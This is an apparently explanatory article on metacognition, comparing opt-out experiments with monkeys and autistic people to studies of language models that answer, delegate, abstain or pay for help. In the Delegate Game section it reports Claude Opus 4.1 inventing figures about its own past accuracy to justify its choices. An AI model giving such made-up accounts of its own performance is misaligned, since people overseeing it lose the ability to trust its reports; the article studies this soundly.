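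Proust also cites experiments with children. In one from 2013, children aged about three and a half learned which animal went with which object, then had to pick the right partner from four. They rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. They gave much the same ratings whether they had remembered or not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when their answer was right. In another experiment, three-year-olds skipped hard trials adaptively, and how well they did so was unrelated to whether they understood that other people can have false beliefs. In a third study, children's skipping and their verbal reports did go together, but the experimenters had first taught the children to put their feelings of uncertainty into words.

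These results are good evidence that children can act on uncertainty before they can report it. The results don't favour Proust over Carruthers, who expected the same separation in autistic people and later helped to test for it. Both think opting out doesn't depend on the ability to attribute mental states.

They disagree about what the cues are about. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on Proust's 2013 book, Langland-Hassan thinks she is open to a challenge from Josef Perner, who observed that an animal might decline a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult. That judgement depends on the animal's own abilities but isn't about the animal, just as "This room is hot" depends on the speaker's body without being an expression of self-awareness.

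Langland-Hassan shows that Proust's own model can be described in Perner's way. One part of the model gathers evidence for each answer until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The other part raises or lowers that threshold depending on how well the animal has done when answering at its current level. Proust treats this second part as managing confidence, but it could equally be managing how difficult a question may be before answering is no longer worthwhile.

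He also worries that too much would count as metacognition. Even a simple movement like swatting a fly relies on processes that predict the result of a command to the muscles and correct the error. If every process that monitors another were metacognitive, such movements would be too.

Langland-Hassan accepts that the animals' tasks are first-order but argues that they still matter. Several philosophers think that people find out what they believe by looking outwards. To learn whether she believes that it is raining, a person considers whether it is raining. Such accounts have trouble explaining how she learns that she *doesn't* know something, since she can't learn this from any fact about the weather. Langland-Hassan suggests that she infers it from how difficult she finds the question. On this view, a monkey that detects difficulty would have one component of human self-knowledge but lack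 the rule for inferring "I don't know" from "this is hard". The proposal is attractive because it explains how macaque behaviour could be a step towards metacognition without being metacognition already. Proust would resist it, because she regards procedural and conceptual metacognition as separate capacities.

### Representing reliability

Proust agrees with Carruthers that declining involves no metarepresentation, but she still calls it metacognition. Shea and colleagues instead define metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, and they argue that animals meet this definition.

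They illustrate this with the judgement of a line's length. The average firing rate of a group of neurons in the visual cortex might represent the length. The spread of firing rates within the group also carries information about how reliable that estimate is, since neurons that agree closely are probably more reliable than neurons that disagree. Carrying this information isn't enough to make the spread a representation of reliability, because many things in a brain correlate with others and have no effect. But if the brain uses the spread to set how much influence the estimate has, the spread counts as representing the estimate's reliability.

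By this standard, metacognition is common. It need not be conscious, and ordinary reinforcement learning could produce it. Shea and colleagues call it *system 1 metacognition*, after the standard label for fast, automatic thinking. They attribute it to many animals, and to people who slow down after errors they didn't notice. *System 2 metacognition* turns such signals into something a person can report. They think it is probably unique to humans and mainly helps people coordinate. Two hunters who both glimpse a rabbit will do better if each can say how good a view he had, because neither can access the signals in the other's head.

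Langland-Hassan's worry about fly-swatting applies here too. Shea and colleagues would presumably accept the consequence, but Carruthers and Williams would not. In the case of attention, Carruthers and Williams hold that a process can use information from another process without representing that process. Shea and colleagues hold that information about a process's reliability becomes a representation of it when the brain uses that information for control. The two groups disagree about what representation is, and no result from an opt-out task bears directly on that question.

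### A partial concession

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams accepted that animals have some *model-free* metacognition, which represents a state or process in oneself without using a model of one's own mind. They still deny that the usual animal tests reveal *model-based* metacognition, which uses such a model, if only a very simple one. Their reason is that human confidence judgements and these tests appear to share no mental resources.

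They considered several candidates for the model-free form, rejected two and accepted two. One of the accepted candidates covers emotions such as curiosity and the signals that arise when a memory search fails. They now think these involve representations with the content *unknown*. The other concerns mental effort. When an animal decides whether to concentrate, it appears to weigh a graded signal of how much of its capacity for controlled thought it is already using.

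The first of these is a real change. In 2019 they explained a monkey's search for hidden food by a curiosity-like state whose content was a question purely about the world, such as where the food is. An animal that represents something as unknown, by contrast, represents its own relation to that thing, even if it has no concept of knowledge.

Hampton's macaques usually declined the test on trials where they saw no sample. By Carruthers's earlier rule, a monkey that finds no picture in memory declines by default, without needing to register that the search failed. But if failed searches produce their own signal, the monkey could be declining because of that signal. It would then be representing something about itself in the sense that Carruthers and Williams now allow.

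### One monkey under four definitions

A macaque might decline to answer about a box because a signal in its brain predicts that its answer will probably be wrong. Whether this is metacognition depends on the definition.

| Proponents | What metacognition requires | Does the macaque qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Couchman and colleagues | A process that assesses and controls first-order thinking | Yes |
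| Proust | Monitoring or control of one's own cognitive activity, with or without concepts | Yes, if the signal reflects how its own processing is going |
| Shea and colleagues | Control that uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process | Yes, if the signal tracks the reliability of a cognitive process |
| Carruthers and Williams | Cognition that represents one's own cognition | No, if the signal stands only for the likely outcome |

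The first and last rows could describe the same animal. Couchman and Carruthers could agree on every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition. Proust objects to defining metacognition as second-order from the start, because that turns a research question into a question of vocabulary. Carruthers and Williams reply, fairly, that comparative psychologists borrowed the word from research on people and shouldn't change its meaning while keeping its prestige.

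Whether an animal meets the conditions in the middle rows is an empirical question. An experimenter could test whether declining depends on the animal's chances of success or its ease of processing by changing one without the other. Suppose a macaque with no history of memory tests sees some pictures repeatedly in the morning. In the afternoon, it sees those pictures and new ones, and must either report whether each appears slightly left or slightly right of a line or decline. The repetition should make the familiar pictures easier to process but shouldn't help the monkey judge their position. If it appraises its chances accurately, it should decline familiar and new pictures equally often. If it declines the familiar ones less, ease of processing is affecting its decision, as Proust would expect.

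*Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that an animal or a person can guide its actions flexibly by registering its own behaviour, such as its hesitation, rather than internal signals. This extends Heyes's idea that apes can track what others do without representing what those others think. Hampton's design already poses a problem for this proposal, because the monkeys decide whether to take the test before they see it.

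The two sides also disagree about evolution. Carruthers and Williams argue that if metacognition were as old as the split between monkeys and humans, people should be better at it. Humans depend so much on learning that natural selection should have improved any inherited ability to monitor it. Yet people's judgements of what they know are only weakly accurate, develop late and vary between cultures, whereas mindreading appears in infancy. One objection is that exact arithmetic also develops late and has to be taught, although animals clearly have a rough sense of number. Carruthers and Williams reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to act on it.

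Couchman and colleagues argue that metacognition came before mindreading. They say the first animal to read minds couldn't have attributed a wish for a biscuit to another without some acquaintance with wanting things itself. But an animal can want things without representing its wants, and natural selection might build in a tendency to treat others as having goals without the animal first examining its own. They also argue that no known species can read minds but fails tests of metacognition. That is true only if passing an opt-out test counts as metacognition. Under Carruthers's definition, a chimpanzee that understood what a rival could see, but declined hard trials by appraising its prospects, would read minds without showing metacognition.

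## Do people use self-knowledge when they take the animals' test?

Smith's group uses people's explanations of why they skipped trials to interpret the behavior of monkeys, which can't explain their choices. When people take the monkeys' test, they produce much the same response curves, and afterwards they say they skipped trials because they knew they were unsure. The group reasons that if awareness of uncertainty made the people skip, it probably made the monkeys skip too.

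This argument assumes that people are right about why they declined, which Carruthers and Williams doubt. People habitually explain behaviour, including their own, by attributing mental states. Someone who has just skipped a hard trial will correctly say she was unsure, but she may have worked that out only when the experimenter asked. Even if she was aware of her doubt at the time, her uncertainty about the lines on the screen could have led her to skip the trial without that awareness playing any part. Carruthers and Williams cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people are poor at telling which of their thoughts and feelings caused an action.

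If they are right, the reports are weak evidence for self-knowledge, but that doesn't show that people decline trials without using it. Carruthers and Williams joined a team of psychologists to test whether they do.

### The opt-out test with autistic adults

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, compared 21 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. They chose autistic people because many find it hard to read other people's minds. On Carruthers's theory, people know their own minds through the same ability, so the autistic group should do worse on any task that requires self-knowledge, but as well as the non-autistic group on a task that requires only an appraisal of risk.

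Two tests confirmed the difference in mindreading. In the first, participants saw a photograph of a person's eyes and picked the word that described the person's feelings. The autistic group got 67% right and the others 76%. In the second, participants described silent films of two moving triangles, which most people explain in terms of plans and tricks. The autistic group scored 45% and the others 65%.

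In the opt-out task, participants had to click on the longer of two lines, or on whichever of two patches had more dots. A correct answer earned 10 pence and a wrong one lost 10 pence. Clicking on a red arrow moved them to the next trial with no gain or loss. If they did nothing for three seconds, they lost 30 pence. The experimenters explained these payments but avoided mentioning uncertainty. Each person did 60 trials, and the experimenters scored how much harder the declined trials were than the ones the person took.

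The second task had no arrow. After each answer, the question "Are you confident?" appeared, and participants clicked "yes" or "no". "Yes" staked 10 pence on the answer, and "no" staked nothing. The score measured how well the yeses and noes matched right and wrong answers. Everyone did the opt-out task first so that the question couldn't influence how they used the arrow.

Both groups declined harder trials than they took, with a small and statistically insignificant difference between the groups (0.31 standard deviations). On the confidence question, the autistic group's answers matched their accuracy significantly less well than the other group's, by 0.67 standard deviations. Mindreading scores explained about 14% of the variation in how well people answered the confidence question, but less than 1% of the variation in how selectively they declined. Performance on the two tasks was not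 significantly correlated (0.12). Nicholson and colleagues concluded that people don't need to represent their own uncertainty to pass the animals' test, though they accept that monkeys might still do so.

The correlation is less informative than it looks, because with 43 people a measured value of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.41. That range includes 0.38, the correlation that the team counts as a real link between mindreading and the confidence question.

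The opt-out score must also have been very noisy. The autistic group took 94% of trials and the other group 87%, so on average people declined only about four of the 60 trials in the first group and eight in the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that if people were tested twice, their two opt-out scores would correlate at 0.3 and their two confidence scores at 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two abilities would then appear as about 0.21 (0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.6)), and a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four.

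The payments help to explain why people declined so rarely. Someone guessing between two lines wins 10 pence half the time and loses 10 pence half the time, so on average a guess is worth as much as choosing the arrow to decline. A person who never declined was therefore playing as well as possible, but the experimenters gave such people a score of zero for lack of adaptive behaviour. Macaques, by contrast, lose feeding time when they answer wrongly.

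Saying "yes" or "no" carried the same stakes as answering or declining, yet participants said "no" on 20 to 24% of trials, roughly two to three times as often as they clicked the arrow to decline. The wording seems to have led them to report a feeling rather than play for money, as they had with the arrow. This gives some support to Nicholson's view that the two tasks use different processes.

### Betting on shapes

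The team's next study, *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), made the comparison tighter with two tasks. One was adapted from the betting game that Kornell's monkeys had played. Participants picked the patch with more pixels, or the lighter shade of blue, and then clicked on a triangle or a circle. The triangle won 30 points if the answer was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while the circle won or lost 10. The other task asked "Are you confident?", with "yes" in place of the triangle and "no" in place of the circle, for the same points. The two tasks therefore differed mainly in what the buttons meant to the person pressing them.

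The first experiment tested 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents, aged about 13 on average, on both tasks. In the second, 160 university students each did one of the tasks, either on its own or while also doing a mindreading task. In the mindreading task, they heard an actor speak a short phrase through headphones and chose which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", fitted the speaker's state of mind.

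The table shows how well the bets or the replies separated right answers from wrong ones, with zero meaning not at all. The scores are on the same scale as those for telling the two patches apart, which averaged about 1.0 for the children and about 1.2 to 1.3 for the students.

| Participants | Triangle or circle | "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Non-autistic children | 1.03 | 1.36 |
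| Students, task alone | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Students, with mindreading task | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The autistic children did about equally well on both tasks, while the other children did better when the question was about confidence. Among the students, the mindreading task clearly reduced the accuracy of the confidence replies, but it hardly affected the bets and didn't affect how well the students told the patches apart.

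Nicholson and colleagues based their conclusions on a ratio, which divides each person's score in the table by that person's ability to tell the patches apart. The ratios showed the same pattern of group differences, and the correlation between the children's ratios on the two tasks was −0.001. But the ratio is erratic when someone can barely tell the patches apart, because the divisor is then close to zero. A person who uses the available evidence fully should score around 1, yet the non-autistic children's ratios for betting had a standard deviation of 2.66. Two scores that noisy would show little correlation even if they measured the same ability. The student data can't show whether performance on the two tasks is correlated, because no student did both.

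A third experiment tested whether any distraction would have made the confidence replies less accurate. New participants answered the confidence question while judging whether a speaker was male or female. One group heard the original phrases. The other heard actors read the words in reverse order in a flat voice, so that the speech conveyed no state of mind. As measured by the ratio, neither version significantly reduced the accuracy of the confidence replies, and accuracy was lower with the mindreading task than with either.

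The unadjusted scores are less clear-cut. The group that judged a speaker's sex from ordinary phrases averaged 1.14, almost the same as the 1.13 of the students who judged feelings. The group that heard reversed phrases averaged 1.43. The experimenters had suspected that listeners might register a speaker's feelings automatically, which would explain the low score for ordinary phrases. But that score could also be low because following a meaningful sentence takes up verbal memory, whether or not the listener thinks about anyone's mind. A 2024 review, *The future of metacognition research*, treats the control task as about as demanding as judging feelings. Nicholson's team is more cautious, because choosing between emotion words that change on every trial may be harder than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female".

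General distraction still can't fully explain the results, because the same mindreading task didn't disrupt the bets. In Smith's macaques, by contrast, a working-memory load disrupted declining. Declining may take more working memory than betting does, or the students' second task may have been less demanding than the monkeys'.

The betting game also scored bets differently from the monkeys' version. If *p* is the chance of being right, the triangle is worth 60*p* − 30 points on average and the circle 20*p* − 10, so the triangle is better whenever *p* is above one half. Kornell's monkeys got a token for a low bet even after a wrong answer, which made the low bet better whenever *p* was below two thirds. The people had no such incentive to bet low, so their low bets may reflect aversion to risk more than the monkeys' low bets do.

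### Other tests of autistic people's confidence

An earlier study also found that autistic people bet about as accurately as others, but they took longer to do it. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, asked 21 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults to compare lines or patches of dots and then bet up to five pence on each answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the autistic group's bets scored 0.37 and the other group's 0.44, which was not a significant difference. The autistic group took 2.09 seconds to bet and the other group 1.83, though the two groups were about equally fast at the comparison itself.

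Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults reached the same accuracy by slower and more deliberate reasoning. Among the non-autistic adults, people who did better on a film-based test of mindreading tended to bet faster (a correlation of −0.73), but this correlation was weak in the autistic group. Across 59 non-autistic people from two samples, those who reported more autistic traits bet less accurately. The team concluded from the link between mindreading and speed that betting must draw on metarepresentation in some way.

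That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which Williams and Nicholson also co-wrote. In that paper, the autistic children's normal betting counts as evidence that bets need no metarepresentation, but here the autistic adults' normal betting counts as a sign that they compensated for a difficulty with it. Both interpretations could be true, since Carpenter's participants knew that they were betting on their own answers, whereas Nicholson's learned only what the shapes paid. But if either interpretation is available whenever autistic people bet well, normal betting is only weak evidence about what betting requires.

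The other half of the argument, that autistic people have trouble judging their own confidence, is also less secure in adults. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) pooled 17 studies with 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. It did not include the betting study, because all 17 used verbal judgements. Autistic people were moderately less accurate overall, but the gap was small in adults, and individual results ranged from 1.4 standard deviations worse to almost one standard deviation better. Nicholson's 2019 study had the largest gap of the five comparisons of adults' confidence judgements.

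Research since then points both ways. In *Computations of confidence are modulated by mentalizing ability*, van der Plas, Livingston and colleagues (2021) found that, among 477 people, those who were better at understanding others also judged their own perceptual decisions better. In a second study, van der Plas and colleagues found both abilities lower in 40 autistic participants than in a matched group. But Fazioli (2026), in the preprint *Enhanced metacognition in autism when perceptual decisions rely solely on sensory evidence*, analysed previously unreported confidence reports from three experiments with a total of 145 autistic and non-autistic people. The autistic participants' estimates of their own uncertainty were less noisy than those of the non-autistic participants when they had to adjust their decisions to how clear a pattern was. Judging how clear a pattern is comes closest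 to what Natua and the macaques had to do.

Brain research also casts some doubt on the idea that one system serves both metacognition and mindreading. Suzuki (2022), in *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*, discusses a study that linked them to distinct parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. If the two abilities are separate, autistic people could be poor at reading others and good at monitoring themselves, and their success at the opt-out task would no longer show that the task is first-order.

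### One capacity or two

Even if a larger study with more reliable scores still found no correlation between declining and answering questions about confidence, the two might be separate forms of metacognition. Both Nicholson's team and Carruthers and Williams accept that possibility. People can also do well on one verbal test of metacognition and badly on another. In one study that Carpenter and Williams cite, people with damage to part of the right prefrontal cortex could judge their confidence in an answer accurately, but were poor at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. Nobody concludes from this that one of the tests has nothing to do with metacognition.

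Carruthers and Williams reply that separating the capacities would weaken their opponents' case. If declining and reporting confidence have nothing in common, the monkeys' ability can't be a first step towards human self-awareness, and people's explanations of why they declined aren't evidence of why monkeys do. This is a serious problem for the argument from human parallels, but less of one for Proust, who already regards procedural and conceptual metacognition as separate.

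Shea and colleagues hold an intermediate view, that people who report their confidence put into words the same kind of signals that control behaviour automatically. The two tasks should therefore correlate at least a little. Shea and colleagues could explain the autistic groups' results as normal signals that were hard to report. If so, people who are equally practised at reporting their confidence should show a clear correlation between the tasks, whereas Carruthers's account predicts none however well they report.

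## What happens when language models may hand a question over?

Unlike a monkey, a language model can say how sure it is when an experimenter asks. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, doesn't trust those answers. Large language models (LLMs) learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of human writing. Some of that writing describes doubt, so a model can write convincingly about its own uncertainty whether or not anything inside it matches the description. Ackerman therefore used the method from the animal experiments and looked at what models do when they can avoid a question.

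### The Delegate Game

In this game, a model and a teammate try to get as many questions right as possible between them. The teammate is fictional, and Ackerman sets its accuracy. He tested 17 models that companies had released between February 2024 and August 2025, in four steps:

1. The model answers every question alone. This baseline test does the job of the forced trials in an animal experiment.
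2. In a new session, the prompt shows the model 50 other questions of the same kind, along with a record of which ones the teammate got right.
3. The model sees a question from the baseline test, of which it has no memory, and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate.
4. Ackerman checks whether the model tended to delegate the questions it had got wrong in step 1.

Suppose the model is right on 80% of the easy half of the questions and 25% of the hard half, and its teammate is right on 40% of each half. If the model answers everything, it scores 52.5%. If it delegates everything, the team scores 40%. If it delegates only the hard half, the team scores 60%, which is better than either could do alone. To delegate this way, the model needs a fair estimate of the teammate's accuracy and some way of telling the two halves apart.

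Ackerman took the questions from two public collections, GPQA (difficult scientific reasoning problems) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). He used both in multiple-choice and short-answer form, making four question sets. The questions were hard enough to leave room for doubt, with models averaging 30% to 75% correct on the multiple-choice sets and 9% to 42% on the short-answer sets.

### Signs of difficulty that anyone could see

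A model could delegate sensibly based on the question alone. If long questions are harder and it delegates the long ones, it will hand over the questions it is more likely to get wrong, though it has used only what Hampton calls a public cue.

Ackerman therefore measured each question's length and its proportion of non-letter characters. He also used the collections' labels, such as topic and a human rating of difficulty. Where possible, he asked the model what share of college-educated people would answer correctly, and treated its reply as another public cue. He then calculated a *partial correlation* between the model's choice and its baseline result, which measures how closely the two are related after removing what the cues can explain. It is 0 if no relationship remains and 1 if the match is perfect.

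The highest value for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation that the cues did not explain. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did on all four. Newer models generally scored higher.

The cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the baseline result did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, meaning that the models delegated more of a kind of question they were relatively good at. For example, several models tended to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Monkeys that bet more on clear pictures without recognising them any better made a similar mistake.

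Ackerman added the teammate partly to weaken such habits. He also tried a simpler game in which a model could pass, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. The results were broadly similar, but passing depended more on how hard the model thought the question would be for people in general. When he asked models directly for their confidence, their ratings followed the surface cues more closely than their choices in the Delegate Game did. Ackerman also accepts that he can't rule out that training taught a model it is bad at certain subjects. Such a model would have learned something true about itself, but it wouldn't need to monitor anything while it read the question.

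### Entropy over the answer options

Whether an answer was right is a crude measure of doubt, because a guess is sometimes right. For some models, Ackerman could use a finer measure, the *entropy* of the probabilities that a model assigns to each letter before it answers a multiple-choice question. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The probabilities below are invented.

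| Question | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Torn between two | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Pure guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

If the model picks A in all three cases and A is correct, the baseline test records three identical successes, even though entropy shows that only the first answer was secure.

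Ackerman correlated the entropy in the baseline test with the later choice to answer or delegate, again removing the surface cues. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model, and it was significantly above zero on both multiple-choice sets for most of the models that supplied probabilities. A model can't read its own output probabilities while it is producing them, so Ackerman infers that it uses some earlier internal signal that correlates with them.

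That signal may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In Ackerman's data, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. A model could therefore follow the signal consistently and still delegate the wrong questions. The signal may also have changed between the two sessions, because nearly 30% of the answers models gave in the game differed from their baseline answers.

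### Who gained from delegating?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose score with delegation was higher than both its own and its teammate's solo scores. It beat the better solo score by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 points on SimpleQA. In most of the other results, the team scored well below what its stronger player would have scored alone.

Part of the problem was each model's threshold for delegating. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models consistently answered too often. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, lists Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as delegating too much and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as delegating too little. The pattern was much the same without a teammate, so misjudging the teammate can't be the main reason. Like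 the capuchins that rarely declined a two-option trial, a model may have a usable uncertainty signal but a badly placed threshold.

The models' explanations did not help to settle this. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice without being asked. In one reply it said it had got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right, and delegated. In another it said it had got 32 right, and answered the question itself. The prompt had not shown which of the model's answers were right, so the model had made up both figures. Ackerman suspects that it either picked the figures to fit its choice or based its choice on them.

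### Answer or delegate, and nothing else

In the multiple-choice game, the model replies with a single letter, either for one of the four answers or for "delegate". As in the dolphin's and Murph's tasks, response competition could therefore link entropy to delegation, because the model may choose "delegate" simply because it doesn't strongly favor any answer.

In Ackerman's control, the possible answers no longer compete with the option to delegate. The model sees the question but may output only "answer" or "delegate". If it chooses to answer, the prompt shows the question again and asks for the answer. He ran this version on selected models that had done well in the main game. Their choices generally still followed their baseline entropy, but less closely.

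Delegation in the main game therefore can't be only a by-product of competition between letters. Competition may account for some of the original effect, although Ackerman notes that the awkward two-stage instructions may have confused the models. The control also doesn't rule out a first-order explanation. Because the model can see the question, it can form a tentative answer internally, and the strength of that answer can make it more likely to choose "answer", much as a monkey can react to a familiar picture before it is allowed to touch it.

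### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model gets a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. It is asked for a different answer without seeing the previous one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would normally answer and then answer differently.

Models change some answers whenever the wording around a question changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the model read that the earlier response had been lost. The score is the increase in changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 30/80, or about 0.38.

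Many models scored above zero, but at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for signs of each, for example by testing whether a model that changed its answer moved to its original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets. Other models did best at delegating, which suggests to Ackerman that predicting one's own answer and judging one's chances of being right are separate skills.

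### Turning confidence up and down

Research on the question has grown quickly since then, but researchers still disagree. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field, present Ackerman's results alongside several studies with much less favourable conclusions, and find no settled definition of metacognition for language models. Several of the newer experiments still use models from Ackerman's period, but they test things he couldn't.

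Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adapted the opt-out test for four models. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first with four options and then with a fifth, to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

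This chosen-forced advantage of about five points is small for so much abstaining. GPT-4o gave 300 correct answers, down from 637 earlier. The frequent abstention was partly what the experimenters had asked for, because they had falsely warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

GPT-4o's choices to answer or abstain followed its earlier confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's general difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was around 77%. But the relationship was loose, and a statistical model that used only confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means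 no improvement over ignoring confidence.

They then altered the signal directly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity researchers can edit. They averaged this activity over trials where the best answer was far ahead of abstaining and over trials where it was only slightly ahead, then took the difference. Without interference, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. It abstained on 7.0% when they added this difference to its activity at the strongest setting, and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. Among the questions Gemma answered, accuracy fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence one.

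Few animal experiments have controlled declining so precisely, but it is open to dispute what Kumaran and colleagues were manipulating. They defined the pattern they turned up and down by how far an answer was ahead of abstaining, so adding it should favour answers over abstention almost by construction. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting from the abstain option to the answers, which response competition also predicts.

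Kumaran and colleagues separately showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. These ratings were worse than the letter probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the letter probabilities. The researchers consider this consistent with a second evaluation of the answer, but don't claim to have established one. If the ratings and the letter probabilities were two noisy readings of a single signal, each would also improve the prediction.

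### Asking for help at a price

In animal experiments, the payoffs determine whether declining makes sense. Ackerman's models lost nothing by delegating except the chance to answer themselves, and Kumaran's models received no score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for asking for help. A model could answer a four-option question itself or consult an expert, and a correct answer from either earned one point. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking, which the model lost even if the expert was wrong.

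If the expert is right 80% of the time and the deductions for asking total 0.2 points, asking earns 0.6 points on average, so a model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 60%. At the highest deduction, 1.5 points, the model scores −0.5 even when the expert is right, whereas it scores 0 for a wrong answer of its own. Asking is then always worse, so the model doesn't need to estimate its confidence.

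The main experiment tested seven openly available models on 2,291 questions, with 54 combinations of expert accuracy and charges. As in the earlier tests, all seven asked the expert more often when their confidence was lower. But at the highest charge, they still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. Four models asked 12 to 14 percentage points *more* often when the waiting charge rose from zero to 0.1. With no charges, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by at least 42 points in every model, but the largest increase was 5.6 points, and four models asked slightly less.

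A wider run covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest charge, 28 models clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those clearly asked on more than half.

The seven models tested by You and colleagues picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When given the accuracies and costs and asked which action would score higher, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always choosing the same action would be right on 50%. When given the two expected scores, they were right on 83.4% to 99.7%. The models evidently had trouble combining the numbers, but the experimenters had switched off their step-by-step reasoning and read the decision from the first token of the reply. The results may not hold for models that have time to calculate.

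Response competition is also a possible explanation here, because the models replied with a digit from 1 to 5, where 5 meant asking the expert. If they had a fairly constant tendency to answer 5, whatever the penalty for asking, they would keep choosing it on uncertain questions even when asking made no sense. This would explain both main results, but not all the details. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking by up to 23 percentage points in five of the seven models, so the tendency to answer 5 depended on the wording.

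Monkeys learn the payoffs of declining over hundreds or thousands of trials, whereas these models were given only a description of them. When You et al. trained three models on the task, the average number of points they lost through bad choices fell by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent between situations in which asking was worth exactly the same.

### Taking the choice away from the model

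Experimenters have also tried showing models their own scores. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models with bets, an opt-out, a choice between easy and hard questions and the option of using a tool. All 16 were overconfident when they bet. Wang then gave them two-part tasks. In subjects where a model was weak, it went ahead alone and got the answer wrong 60% of the time on average. Showing the models their scores by subject made no significant difference. When an outside program used those scores to restrict what a model could do alone, the figure fell to 14.3%.

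The size of that fall is less informative than it seems, because Wang didn't count a delegated or abandoned question as a failure. Any program that stops models from answering in their weak subjects will reduce the count, even if it also blocks answers that would have been right. It is more informative that the scores didn't change the models' behaviour, which fits the indifference to stated accuracy that You and colleagues found.

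You and colleagues tested an outside rule using a score that counts both kinds of mistake. Eight models answered 2,000 general-knowledge questions or passed them to a larger model. The rule chose between the same two candidate answers by comparing the model's stated confidence, adjusted for its usual accuracy, with the expected score for asking. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A second rule, which ignored confidence in the particular question and used one overall accuracy figure for each model, did as well as the first or very slightly better.

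## What do the animal experiments teach about reading an AI system's uncertainty?

A language model may say "I don't know" for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, though users would like to take it as a report on what the model knows. Over decades, critics of animal metacognition have listed reasons other than uncertainty why an animal might decline a trial, and most of them have a counterpart in language models. The table pairs each explanation with its counterpart and a control that would test it.

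| Explanation in animals | Counterpart in a language model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to stimuli that have led to errors | Learned signs of a hard question, such as its length or topic | Change what the model knows but not the wording of the question |
| Reward history | Training that pays for guessing or for abstaining | Vary the payoffs, or compare copies of the model from different stages of training |
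| Response strength | The spread of probability over the possible answers | Find questions where the spread is misleading, or alter it directly |
| Response competition | "I don't know" competes with the answers for the same reply | Make the model choose whether to answer before it can answer |
| Behavioural cues, such as hesitation | The model's own written reasoning, which it can use as evidence | Ask before it has written anything |
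| Undeserved confidence in clear pictures | Undeserved confidence when a question contains a familiar name | Ask obscure questions about famous people |

### Training that pays for guessing

Murph's experimenters chose his rewards, but a language model's rewards are harder to trace because they come from training that finished before anyone tested it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard tests of language models favour guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

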